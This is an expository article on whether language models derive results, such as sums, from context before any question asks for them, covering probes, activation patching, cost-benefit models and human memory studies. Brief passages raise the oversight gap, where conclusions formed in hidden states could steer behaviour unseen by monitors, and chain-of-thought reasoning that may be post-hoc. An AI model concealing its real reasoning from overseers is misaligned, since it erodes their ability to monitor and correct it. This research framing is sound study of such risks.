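# How far language models compute answers to questions nobody has asked

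## What it means for a model to compute something nobody asked for

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It takes in the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers trained further to answer people. People often paste in their material first and put the question underneath, such as a contract followed by "when can the tenant leave?" or a page of code followed by "does this work?". The model's architecture prevents it from using the question when it processes the contract or the code, so anything it works out in that processing is something it wasn't asked for.

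A model does unrequested computation when it internally derives a result that no instruction or question has yet called for. Take the sentence "The shop sold 14 tickets in the morning and 23 in the afternoon." Someone may then ask for the total (37), the difference (9), or which part of the day sold more, or the text may change the subject. The answers all follow from the sentence, as do any number of less likely results, such as the product of the two figures (322) or the fact that the total is prime. By the end of the sentence, a model could have derived several of these, or it could have kept only the two numbers until more was needed. Deriving 37 before anything needs it is advance computation, whether or not the result turns out to be useful, and it takes up capacity that the model could have used for something else.

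Computation that nobody asked for raises three questions. The first is how much of it models do, and most of the difficulty in measuring this is in interpreting the results. The second is why training would produce it, since training rewards a model for predicting the text in front of it, and the answer to an unasked question may never appear in that text. The third is how it affects oversight. The people and programs that supervise a model mostly see its input and output, and a conclusion the model forms while reading could steer its behaviour without appearing in either. That could widen the oversight gap, which is the part of what causes a model's behaviour that its overseers cannot see in what they monitor.

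### Why a question cannot reach back

Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector that researchers call the residual stream. This is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and as many as tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the view of the residual stream that later work has largely adopted. The vector starts out encoding little more than the token itself. Each layer of the model then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Each result stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it, which is why *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as a shared memory.

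A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the vector at one token to the vector at another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on one position's vector at a time. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the state h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

So if the state at "23" is to contain anything about the 14, some attention step has to fetch it from the earlier position.

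Models that generate text are trained to predict the next word. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains that this task would be trivial if the model had access to that word, so a causal mask hides all later tokens from the attention step. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) states that attention at a given position reads only from that position and earlier ones, and that the MLP reads only from that position.

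A language model's output at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) state in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* This follows by induction on the layers. At the bottom of the stack, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. If every vector at some layer depends only on its own token and the ones before it, the same is true of the next layer, which adds only quantities it computes from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The same therefore holds at every layer to the top.

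A context position is a token that comes before the question, such as the full stop after "afternoon". Because of the causal mask, its state is the same whether the next words are "How many in total?", "What was the difference?" or nothing at all. If that state contains a 37 that the model derived, the model did so without a request, and we can establish this without asking it for its reasons. The earliest state that could contain the 37 is the one at "23", because earlier states have no access to that number.

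The mask also has practical effects. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) studies multiple-choice tests that put the answer options before the passage. The options' states then can't draw on the passage, so the model has to match the two entirely at the final position. The passage accounted for 0.335 of the prompt's measured influence on the answer in this order, and 0.797 when it came first. Repeating the options after the passage should lift the restriction, because the second copy can attend to the passage. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) uses the same restriction to answer several questions about one text in a single pass. All the questions use the same states for the text, and extra masks keep them from attending to each other.

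The argument fails for models like BERT, which read in both directions. It also doesn't rule out the influence of earlier text. An instruction before the ticket sentence ("add up the sales") can affect what the model computes at the full stop, as can worked examples that show what sort of question is coming. In those cases the sum is hardly unrequested. Training also affects what the model computes there. A model trained on thousands of school arithmetic problems may routinely add any two counts of the same thing. The sum is still unrequested, because nothing in the text calls for it, but it is probably best understood as preparation for what usually comes next.

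### Probes and state replacement

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's internal state. Probes are usually linear, with the prediction given by g(W·h + b), where h is the state, W and b are numbers fitted to examples, and g turns the scores into a choice. To look for the total at the full stop, a researcher would write several thousand versions of the ticket sentence with different numbers, run the model on each, save the vector at the full stop from one layer, and fit W and b so that the prediction matches the total. The researcher would then test the probe on sentences that weren't used to fit it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, fitted each of their probes to 10,000 arithmetic problems and tested it on 2,000 others, with no sum appearing in both sets. They trained a separate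 probe for every position, layer and variable.

Probing predates today's chatbots. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that recover, from a model's representations of a text's tokens, whether statements about the situation in the text are true, false or still unknown. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) treats a simple probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the information in the model's internal state, since the state may hold the fact in a form that the probe cannot read. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the state, but not that the model uses it.

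State replacement, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, is the standard way to test whether a model uses the information in its internal state. Researchers replace part or all of an internal state with one from another prompt and see whether the output changes to match. In the ticket example, the original sentence reports sales of 14 and 23, and the other prompt could report 30 in the morning and 41 in the afternoon. The researcher saves the state at the other prompt's full stop, then runs the original sentence followed by "How many in total?", using the saved state at the original full stop. If the answer changes from 37 to 71, something in the saved state caused the change. It could be the total or the pair 30 and 41, so a stricter version replaces only the part of the state that a probe has identified. If the answer stays at 37, the model may not have used the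 state at the full stop, or it may have used the states at "14" and "23", which the researcher left unchanged.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this method on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model short stories about two characters filling containers with drinks, and asked what one character believed a container held. In one pair of stories, the right answer was coffee for the original and tea for the other. When they replaced the original's state at the last token of the prompt with the other story's state beyond layer 56, the model answered tea. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, it answered beer, the drink in the original story that had the same position as tea in the other. At those layers, then, the state held a pointer to a place in the story and the model had not yet fetched the drink, which would have been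 hard to show with a probe alone. The pattern held across 80 such pairs.

### Four grades of evidence

"The model knows the total by the full stop" could mean several things, and studies that seem to disagree are often about different meanings. Here are the possible meanings for the ticket sentence, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. Stored: the states at the context positions hold the ingredients, 14 and 23, in a form that later steps can retrieve.
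2. Decodable: a probe can read 37 from the state at the full stop.
3. Computed: the model's own layers have added the numbers, and the state contains a 37 over and above the 14 and the 23.
4. Used: later steps take up that 37, so that changing it changes what the model writes.

It is easy to show that models store information from what they read, and nobody doubts that they do. Storage may also be most of what a sensible reader needs. Prakash and colleagues point out that a model in training doesn't know what comes next. They suggest that it does better to store useful items where it can retrieve them for a later question than to resolve every possible question about a story in advance.

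Kudo and colleagues' results show how much what a model stores can differ from what a probe can decode. Their problems were chains of equations such as A = 1 + B, B = 2, followed by A = ?, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They probed the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B at every position before that reasoning began. The probes recovered values stated in the text, like B = 2, every time. At the best position and layer, they recovered values that took one sum to work out in 36 to 51 percent of cases, and values two or three steps away in about 17 to 23 percent. The probed positions included the question, which showed which value was needed, but this seems to have made little difference. In one set of problems, the probes recovered a value that the question did not need 44 percent of the time, against 48 percent for a needed value that was just as easy to work out.

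Something similar happens with facts that involve no arithmetic. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts in which objects are moved into, out of and between seven boxes, ending with a query about one box. At the last token, after the query, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in that box with an accuracy near 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. When the probes had to identify the box of every object mentioned, their accuracy stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps no running account of all the boxes and gathers the relevant information once the query is clear. This is evidence against a complete set of answers in one vector, though a model might still work out a few likely ones.

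A model has not necessarily computed a total just because a probe can decode it from the model's state. If the state contains 14 and 23 in readable form, the probe can do the addition itself, and a researcher who then reports that the model "has" the total is partly reporting on the probe. Even if the model did compute the total, it may not use it. Barez and colleagues note that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. A model might well derive 37 at the full stop, leave it there, and add the numbers again when someone asks.

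*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found something close to this second addition in Llama-3-8B. The researchers tested whether the model, given a sum such as A + B + C, needs to compute A + B at the token B and store it before adding C. Through nearly half the layers, they replaced the state of every token with an average over other problems that had the same token in the same place, which removed any information it had picked up from other tokens. Then, for two layers, they let only the last token receive information from the others, so no other token could combine the numbers. After that, they cut the last token off again. This restricted model still solved 99.5 percent of the problems that the full model solved. So the model does not need a stored partial sum, though the intact model may still compute one. The prompts also contained only a sum, so the arithmetic was requested.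 If models delay the addition even then, the claim that one computes 37 unasked in the middle of a paragraph about a shop needs direct evidence.

### Two things that look like it

A model also computes the words it is about to write. Suppose it is writing a report on the shop and has reached "Altogether they sold". The state at "sold" will carry the 37 because the model is about to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that a probe placed just before a model mentions one of the possible answers may be detecting the upcoming mention rather than a settled choice. On two of the test sets, the option about to be written was a strong competing explanation for what the probe detected. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the final answer was the dominant explanation in Qwen3-8B.

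The line between answering an unasked question and preparing for upcoming text is not always clear. The model predicts a continuation at every position in the context, and many texts that give two sales figures go on to give the total. If the model has computed the total, 37, by the full stop, it could be preparing to state it in the next sentence. The clearest cases are those where the model computes a result that no likely next sentence would use.

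The other lookalike is an answer that the model reaches after the question but before its written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe that reads the model's internal state at the last token before the steps begin, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The probe takes the average state over problems where the model later answers yes, subtracts the average over those where it answers no, and scores new problems by how closely their states align with the difference. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which summarizes such work, the probe ranks a random yes above a random no more than 90% of the time on most tasks, compared with 50% for guessing, and pushing the state along the probe's direction flips the answer in over half of cases.

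This is relevant to whether written reasoning is honest. But by the time the model reaches the colon, someone has asked for the answer. The model's state at the colon can depend on every word of the question, so the causal mask doesn't guarantee that the model computed the answer without being asked.

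## When computing an answer in advance pays

A reader who adds 14 and 23 at the end of the ticket sentence benefits only if someone asks a question that involves the total. Whether doing the sum early is worthwhile depends on how likely such a question is and how much harder the sum would be later. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this trade-off in people, game-playing programs and web services. Their work helps predict which unasked questions a language model should answer early, provided that training makes good use of the model's capacity.

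### The value of a computation

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that psychologists explain the mind as making the best use of limited computational resources. Classical models of rational choice assume that people pick the action with the highest expected utility, however long it takes to find. Lieder and Griffiths subtract the cost of the thinking. Among all the procedures a brain could carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

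expected utility of the result − expected cost of reaching it

Thinking through a choice takes time and attention that a person could have used for something else. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. They may take the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the remaining five. One of those might be better, but finding out takes effort.

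Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already found good procedures for most decisions, and that people apply these without solving this optimization problem in their heads. In a language model, training would play that role. The model could then compute the right things early without weighing, as it reads, whether each computation is worth the effort.

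In earlier AI work, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treated each step of a search through possible moves as a decision with its own utility. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation in general as the improvement in the final decision expected from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for the computing.

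*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) applies this to the board game Othello. The program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest net value, and moves when no remaining computation has a positive net value. Against a standard program that searched six moves deep, it won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for the other program. It skips any position whose value could not change the choice of move. By the same test, the product of the two figures in the ticket sentence, 322, is worth computing only if it could change something the model later writes.

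*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing everything relevant would improve a decision by 0.3 and each computation costs 0.01, the limit is an average of 30 computations. The paper also shows that judging each computation as if it were the last tends to make a program stop too early, because it often takes several to change a decision. For example, the total of 37 could look useless by that standard even if it were the first of two steps in working out the number of empty seats in a hall.

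### The break-even rule

To decide whether to compute before a question arrives, we can compare the expected costs of two plans. Let p be the probability that someone asks the question. A system that waits pays only if the question comes, so its expected cost is

p × cost later

A system that works ahead pays for the computation and for holding the result in any case. It pays for fetching the result only if the question comes:

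cost now + cost of holding + p × cost of fetching

Working ahead is therefore cheaper when

p × (cost later − cost of fetching) > cost now + cost of holding

Suppose computing an answer takes 10 units of resources after the question is asked and 2 in advance. Storing an answer computed in advance takes another 0.5, and fetching it takes 1 if the question is asked. Computing in advance then takes less on average if the chance of the question is above 2.5/9, or about 0.28. If the chance is one in two, waiting takes 5 units on average and computing in advance takes 3. If it is one in ten, waiting takes 1 and computing in advance takes 2.6.

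In this example, doing the work now takes a fifth of the resources it would take later. If it took 10 units at either time, the break-even probability would be 10.5/9, which is more than 1, so working ahead would not be worthwhile even for a question certain to be asked. For a single question, then, computing the answer in advance is worthwhile only when it moves the work to a time when it takes fewer resources.

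Facebook has used a rule of this kind to prepare the data for a section of its app before the user opens it, but only when the predicted probability of a visit passes a threshold (Wang, Wang and Ma, 2020, *Predictive Precompute with Recurrent Neural Networks*). In one of the paper's datasets, users opened the section in 11.1% of sessions, and 36% of users never opened it in 30 days, so preparing it for everyone would mostly have been a waste. A neural network that uses each user's history made better predictions, which raised successful preparations by 7.81% over an earlier method. Facebook also prepares some data hours ahead, which moves the work from peak hours to quiet ones.

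One result can also help answer several questions. The total of 37 helps with "How many in total?", "Did they sell more than 30?" and "How many of the 40 seats stayed empty?". If the system would otherwise redo the sum for each question, p in the rule becomes the expected number of questions that use the result. Suppose each of the three questions has a probability of 0.1. An answer that helps with only one of them is far below the threshold of 0.28, but the total has 0.3 expected uses, which is just above it. With ten such questions, a probability of 0.028 each would be enough. So a system should often compute a shared intermediate result even when none of the final answers is worth preparing. The advantage is smaller if the system would keep the total after first computing it, because then it would only have to do the sum once if it waited, however many questions followed.

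### Reuse, planning and replay

Memoization is storing a program's results for reuse. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) reviews evidence that people do something similar in mental arithmetic, mental imagery, planning and reasoning about probabilities. It describes amortization as a distributed form of memoization, which recent neural networks have made possible. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) presents algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. Training a language model is similar. It can make the model quick at addition, but it can't supply the total for a sentence the model has never seen. The model still has to derive the 37, either as it reads the sentence or afterwards.

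In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) tested whether people reuse their conclusions. They asked 146 volunteers to judge which officers in an army had defected after the enemy tried to bribe them. The answer to one question was a component of the answer to a harder one. When people got the simpler question first, their answers to it helped to predict their answers to the harder one (correlation 0.28). The researchers found no such link among people who got the simpler question afterwards. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster when the simpler one came first. But the researchers asked for the component in both experiments, so the results provide little evidence about what people work out unasked.

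Gershman and Goodman also consider which conclusions are worth storing. Complex ones save more time but take up more memory. Common ones should have priority over rare ones, and a person doesn't need to store a conclusion they can assemble from others already in memory. This is an argument against computing sums in advance, because a reader who has stored 14 and 23 and can easily add them gains little from storing 37 as well.

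Richard Sutton's Dyna, a design for AI agents from around 1990, comes closer to computing answers before they are needed. A Dyna agent learns a model of its world, uses it to plan, and stores the results as reactions it can use immediately. When the agent acts, "no planning intervenes between perception and action", according to *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* describes the benefit as minimal delay in acting, while planning gradually improves the stored reactions. The agent can't plan for every situation at once, so it needs some way to choose which to plan for first.

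Mattar and Daw, in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (2018), propose a rule for this. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is at a particular place. They also fire at times when it is somewhere else, which neuroscientists call replay. Mattar and Daw treat each replayed memory as a planning step that updates the estimated value of one action in one place, and they rank the steps by

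gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the rat can expect from the place onwards because the update improves its choice there. *Exploring replay* explains that an update has no gain unless it changes what the animal does. Need is how often the rat can expect to be in that place, with sooner visits counting for more. A memory's score is its gain times its need. A memory with a gain of 4 and a need of 0.1 scores 0.4, so it ranks below one with a gain of 1 and a need of 0.5, which scores 0.5.

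For an unasked question, need corresponds to the number of times the answer is expected to be used, and gain to how much each use saves. Multiplying the two gives the order in which to compute answers. Deciding where to stop also requires counting the resources used, as in the break-even rule.

### What the costs are in a transformer

Every layer of a transformer runs at every token, so the model does the same number of multiplications whether or not any of them help compute a sum in advance. The information it keeps from each position for later tokens also takes up the same amount of memory whatever it contains. If arithmetic and memory were all that mattered, the model should compute every answer it can in advance.

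The main drawback of computing the sum early is probably that it crowds the residual stream. The residual stream at the full stop is a vector of fixed length, and the model also uses it to predict the next word. If a layer adds the total to that vector, the total may overlap with other features and make them harder for later layers to read. The weights that do the addition also can't be fully devoted to something else. As a result, the model predicts other tokens slightly less well.

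The rule can use the same units as training. Developers train a language model to reduce its loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Advance computation pays when

expected number of later uses × loss saved per use > loss added by crowding

Suppose, using invented figures, that the total comes up later in one text out of a hundred, and that having it ready then reduces the loss by 0.5. The expected reduction is 0.005. Even though the question is rare, computing the total early lowers the overall loss if crowding adds 0.002, but not if it adds 0.01. Training could in principle find this balance, because the loss at later tokens also affects how training adjusts the computation at earlier ones.

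The saving per use is the difference between having the total ready and adding the numbers when the question arrives. A transformer's layers run at the question too, so adding late takes no more arithmetic than adding early. Adding early therefore helps only if the model would add less accurately at the question, most likely because it has too few layers there.

A calculation step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers and needs ten for an addition and ten for a subtraction. It reads the ticket sentence and then the question "How many of the 40 seats stayed empty?", and the last token's state represents what the question asks for only after layer 12. If the model starts the addition then, it fetches the numbers 14 and 23 in layer 13, adds them in layers 14 to 23, and would need layers 24 to 33 for the subtraction, one more layer than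 it has.

Now suppose the model has already derived the total at the full stop by layer 15. At the last token, it can fetch the total in layer 16 and subtract it from 40 in layers 17 to 26, with six layers to spare. In this case, the model gets the right answer only because it computed the total in advance.

For this to work, the total has to be ready by a middle layer, because a later token can read it only in layers above the one that completed it. If the full stop's state contains the 37 only after layer 30, the model can still retrieve and output it, but too few layers remain for a subtraction that takes ten.

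A model can also save layers in other ways. The last token's early layers could add 14 and 23 before its state represents what is being asked. This would save as many layers, but the total would be at the last token rather than at a context position. A model that reasons in writing can output "37" and start again from the first layer at the next token. Short calculations may not need the extra layers. The restricted Llama-3-8B that Mamidanna and colleagues tested combined no numbers through nearly half its layers, and still solved almost all the sums that the full model could.

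### Which questions a model should answer early

If training balances these costs well, several patterns should follow.

- Models should favour the results that texts like the one in front of them usually go on to use. After two sales figures, that means the total or the difference. The fact that 37 is prime should appear rarely, if at all.
- A result that many questions share should appear more often than one that serves a single question, even when no single question is likely.
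- Results that feed further steps should appear more often than results that are themselves the final answer, and they should be ready by the middle layers.
- There should be little early work on answers that the model can find in one step once the question arrives. If the text states which box the key is in, attention can fetch the box directly, and an advance answer saves almost nothing.
- Wider models, which have longer state vectors, should do more of it, because crowding costs them less. Extra layers could have the opposite effect, since a deep model has more room to do the work after the question.

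The last prediction would be awkward to test on commercial models, because developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper.

### Precomputing in text

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested systems that compute in advance by writing. They split mathematics problems into a context and a question. During what they call sleep time, they gave a model only the context and told it to draw inferences and rewrite the context in a form that might help later. They then gave the model the question, the rewritten context and a small budget of tokens for its answer.

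One context describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. From the rules alone, a model can work out that Bob can force a win when the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. The question was how many stack sizes up to 2024 let Bob do this. A model that has already found the pattern only has to count those sizes to get the answer, 809.

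Lin and colleagues tested sleep-time compute, in which a model works on the context before the question arrives, on school-level word problems and 60 competition problems. On both sets, the models reached the same accuracy as without it while using about a fifth of the tokens after the question. More work in advance raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and up to 18% on the competition problems. However, OpenAI's o1 improved little, and on the word problems five rewritings of the context generally worked better than ten.

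When the models had a large token budget for answering, those given the original word problem did slightly better than those given the rewritten context. Lin and colleagues suggest that the rewritten context contained distracting material. If so, computing results that go unused can make answers slightly worse. The pattern was similar on software tasks. Working ahead reduced later token use by up to about a third when budgets were small, but with large budgets, the agents that hadn't worked ahead were better at identifying which files to change.

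The researchers also had OpenAI's o3-mini generate extra questions for each word problem, so that one rewritten context could be used to answer many questions. They counted a token after the question as ten times as expensive as one before it, because fast responses cost more to provide. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The method did less well with fewer questions, as the break-even rule predicts. The size of the saving depends on the assumed tenfold price difference.

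Sleep-time compute had a larger advantage over ordinary answering when the questions were more predictable. Lin and colleagues sorted the word problems into five groups by the probability that another language model, Llama-2-70B, gave to the question after reading the context. But the more predictable questions were also much simpler, so predictability may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner test would compare predictable and unpredictable questions that take the same number of steps.

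These results show that some useful work on these problems doesn't depend on the question, but they leave open whether a model does that work in its hidden states when it only reads the context. Lin and colleagues told their models to prepare. For the competition problems, the prompt said that the rest of the problem would come later and asked for as many inferences as possible. The models could also do far more computation, because each token they wrote gave them another pass through all their layers, with their earlier inferences available to read. A model that only reads the context gets one pass per token.

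### Whether the rule can fail

One objection is that a resource-rational explanation can be fitted to any result. If researchers find a 37 at the full stop, they can conclude that the question was likely enough to justify computing it. If they find none, they can conclude that the crowding would have outweighed the benefit. The last step in Lieder and Griffiths' procedure is to revise the assumed problem or constraints when predictions fail and try again, so a failed prediction usually counts against the assumed constraints rather than the idea of optimal resource use. The process may even end with large errors remaining, provided that the analyst has made reasonable attempts to model the constraints from the evidence. Lieder and Griffiths make only a modest claim for resource rationality, calling it a "methodological device" and writing that it is too early to know how resource-rational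 people are.

Even if a language model computes answers in advance when they would help with later questions, that may not be why it computes them. Research on replay in animals illustrates the problem. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) presents a model that accounts for existing findings using principles of memory, without assuming that replay improves behaviour. It also cites experiments in which animals' replay seemed unrelated to what they preferred to do. A language model could likewise add any two counts of the same thing because addition was useful in other texts, not because someone might ask for the total.

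The objection is much weaker if researchers fix the quantities in the rule before they look inside the model. They can estimate the probability of a question by counting how often it follows similar passages in the training data, or by using a language model's predictions, as Lin and colleagues did. The harm from crowding is harder to measure, but some comparisons don't require measuring it. For example, the total and the difference come from the same two numbers and probably take up similar space. If texts ask for the total ten times as often as the difference, the model should compute the total at the full stop at least as often as it computes the difference. If a model regularly computed the difference but not the total, that would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

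A stronger test is to change how likely each question is and see whether the computation changes too. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test with people. It proposes that people learn to make inferences that suit the questions they usually meet. Changing the mix of questions controlled whether people gave too little weight to new data or to prior probabilities.

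Researchers could test the rule in language models by training two small models on the same short stories about sales, each followed by a question. One model would mostly see questions about totals and the other mostly questions about differences. According to the rule, each model should come to compute the result it usually needs more often than the other result at the end of the figures, at least when the questions require further steps. The rule would fail for these models if both computed the two results equally often, or if neither changed as its main type of question became more common. Several unrelated sentences should separate the figures from the question, because otherwise a model might compute "37" simply to predict one of the next few words.

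## What people work out and remember without being asked

Psychologists studied unrequested computation in people long before language models existed, mostly by asking volunteers questions they did not expect. Some experiments test memory for material the volunteers were not told to learn, which would be the 14 and the 23 in the ticket example. Others test whether people draw conclusions while reading that nobody has asked them for, and these conclusions are more like the 37.

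### Surprise memory tests

People often remember things they made no effort to learn, which psychologists call incidental learning. To study it, they give volunteers a task involving some words without mentioning memory, then ask them to recall the words. Hyde and Jenkins (1969), in *Differential Effects of Incidental Tasks on the Organization of Recall*, used a list of 24 words. Some volunteers rated how pleasant each word was, some estimated how many letters it had, and some checked whether it contained an "e". Those who rated pleasantness recalled about two thirds of the list, roughly as much as people who had tried to learn it. Those who checked for an "e" recalled about two fifths. Warning people about the test changed these figures only slightly.

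Till and Jenkins found the same advantage for pleasantness ratings when the task changed from word to word (*The effects of cued orienting tasks on the free recall of words*). Their volunteers heard each word and then a letter indicating which task to do. The advantage therefore seems to come from what people do with each word, not from a frame of mind they adopt for the whole list.

Craik and Tulving (1975), in *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory*, asked students a question about each of 60 words and then showed the word for a fifth of a second. The question could be about the word's appearance (is it in capitals?), its sound (does it rhyme with "train"?) or its meaning (would it fit this sentence?). The students then took an unexpected test in which they had to pick out the 60 words from a list of 180. When the right answer to the question had been yes, they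 recognized 15% of the words after a question about appearance and 81% after one about meaning. Questions about meaning took longer to answer, but the extra time does not explain the difference. In another experiment, a complicated task about a word's form took longer than an easy one about its meaning, yet people remembered the words less well.

Students who knew about the test in advance recalled more words, but the pattern was the same. Craik and Tulving also paid students 1, 3 or 6 cents for each word they recognized. The rate depended on the type of question, and students knew the rates beforehand. They recognized fewer of the words with questions about appearance than of the others, even when they earned the most for them. The rates didn't affect how many words of any type they recognized. Craik and Tulving concluded that what people remember depends on the kind of processing they do,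 not on whether they intend to learn.

Later work gives intention a larger role. Block, in *Intent to remember briefly presented human faces and other pictorial stimuli* (2009), points out that a 1973 study by Hyde and Jenkins found an effect of intention of 0.30 standard deviations. The effect of the task was much larger, up to 2.17, and some later writers reported that intention had no effect. In one of Block's experiments, people counted the cars in a rapid series of pictures that included faces. Those who knew that a memory test would follow recognized 64% of the faces, compared with 51% for those who did not, and mistook fewer new faces for ones they had seen.

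Popov and Dames (2023), in *Intent Matters*, found that the effect of trying to remember depends heavily on the design of the experiment. In their last experiment, people judged how often they would come across the object named by a word in a pictured scene. After each judgement, a coloured border showed whether they had to remember the word. They later recalled 40.8% of the words they had to remember and 14.4% of the rest. The difference almost disappeared when one group had to remember every word and another only made the judgements, with the groups recalling 23.9% and 21.2% respectively.

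Popov and Dames suggest that people with only weak memories report words they are less sure of. They then recall about as many words as everyone else, but also produce more words from earlier lists. If so, equal recall doesn't mean equally strong memories. Being less strict could not help when people had to choose which of three scenes had appeared with a word, and on that test intending to remember gave an advantage of 4 to 5 percentage points in both designs. Craik objected that intention adds nothing when the task already leads people to process the material in the best way. Dames and Popov (2023), in *Intent Matters for Memory, Most of the Time for Most People*, reply that intention usually leads to more effective processing than such tasks do.

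According to McDaniel and Masson's *Long-term retention*, processing words for meaning without trying to learn them is enough for good recall immediately afterwards, but may not be enough a day later.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, people store much that nobody asked them to, and what they store depends strongly on what they are doing at the time. But the researchers asked these volunteers to think about the meaning of each word, so the results show that people remember some of what they process for a task after it ends, not that they work out new things unprompted.

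### Counting without trying

How often something has happened is a better example of a derived result, because no single event contains it. Hasher and Zacks (1979), in *Automatic and effortful processes in memory*, distinguish mental operations that need attention from automatic ones, which need very little and do not interfere with other tasks. They later argued, in *Automatic processing of fundamental information* (1984), that people register frequency automatically. In the evidence they reviewed, instructions, practice, age and ability usually made no difference.

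Volunteers in such studies might have guessed that a memory test was coming. To disguise the purpose, Hasher, Zacks and colleagues (1987), in *Truly incidental encoding of frequency information*, had people solve anagrams, complete sentences or name pictures. People could still judge how often they had seen each item. In one of the experiments, warning them about the test did not improve their judgements.

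Alba, Chromiak and colleagues (1980), in *Automatic encoding of category size information*, showed people members of various categories without naming the categories. Someone might see "robin", "hammer" and "sparrow", but never "bird". People could still estimate how often each category had come up. Alba and colleagues suggested that people register this when they see the items. The alternative is that people work it out only when asked, by recalling a few birds and judging from how easily they come to mind.

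People seem to pick up how often things occur without trying, but they do it better when they have attention to spare. The claim that frequency counting is fully automatic has not held up well. Naveh-Benjamin and Jonides (1986), in *On the Automaticity of Frequency Coding*, found that a competing task and the way people processed the items both affected their judgements of frequency. Other research found a modest decline with age.

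### Failing to report what one has just used

People remember a lot by accident, but Chen and Wyble (2015), in *Amnesia for Object Attributes*, found that they often don't remember something they have just used. Their volunteers repeatedly saw a letter among several digits and reported where the letter was. Then, without warning, the researchers showed four letters and asked which one had just appeared. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Paying Attention Doesn't Mean You'll Remember What You Saw*, only 25% of people chose correctly, the same rate as guessing. People did far better on the following trials, once they expected the question. Chen and Wyble call this failure attribute amnesia.

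People can tell a letter from a digit without noticing which letter it is, so some volunteers may never have identified the letter. But Chen and Wyble found similar results when people had to locate an even number or an odd one, which seems to require identifying the number.

In a replication reported in *Neural dissociation of attention and working memory through inhibitory control*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had people report the location of a face. When they were then unexpectedly asked to pick out the face they had just located, 24 of 49 could. On later trials, when they expected the question, at least 34 of 49 could. When people did not expect the question, brain scans showed less activity in a region that processes the identity of faces, but no difference in a region that detects faces as a category. Liu and colleagues think that the brain actively keeps the identity out of working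 memory, the short-term store for the task at hand, which would mean that leaving a result out of memory can itself take some work. Their analysis of how the regions influence each other supports this explanation, as do experiments in which they stimulated the region they think is responsible.

Attribute amnesia is much weaker with unfamiliar stimuli, according to *Attribute amnesia is greatly reduced with novel stimuli*. In *Meaningful objects avoid attribute amnesia due to incidental long-term memories*, Sasin, Markov and Fougnie (2023) tested pictures of everyday objects. People could still say whether they had seen an apple pie or a pumpkin pie, but not whether it was whole or cut. *Surprise! Draw the Scene* contrasts attribute amnesia with studies in which people who search a scene remember much of what they saw. *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information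 compared to adults* reports that young children also do better than adults. The failure may therefore partly be a learned skill, since an adult who has seen the same few letters dozens of times has little reason to remember the latest one.

Because of attribute amnesia, a failed answer does not prove that a person never identified what they were asked about. Someone who cannot say which number appeared may have identified it half a second earlier.

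### What readers infer

Suppose a story says that an actress suddenly fell from the fourteenth floor. A reader may store only the fact that she fell, or may also infer that she is dead. Psychologists have long disagreed about how often readers make such inferences.

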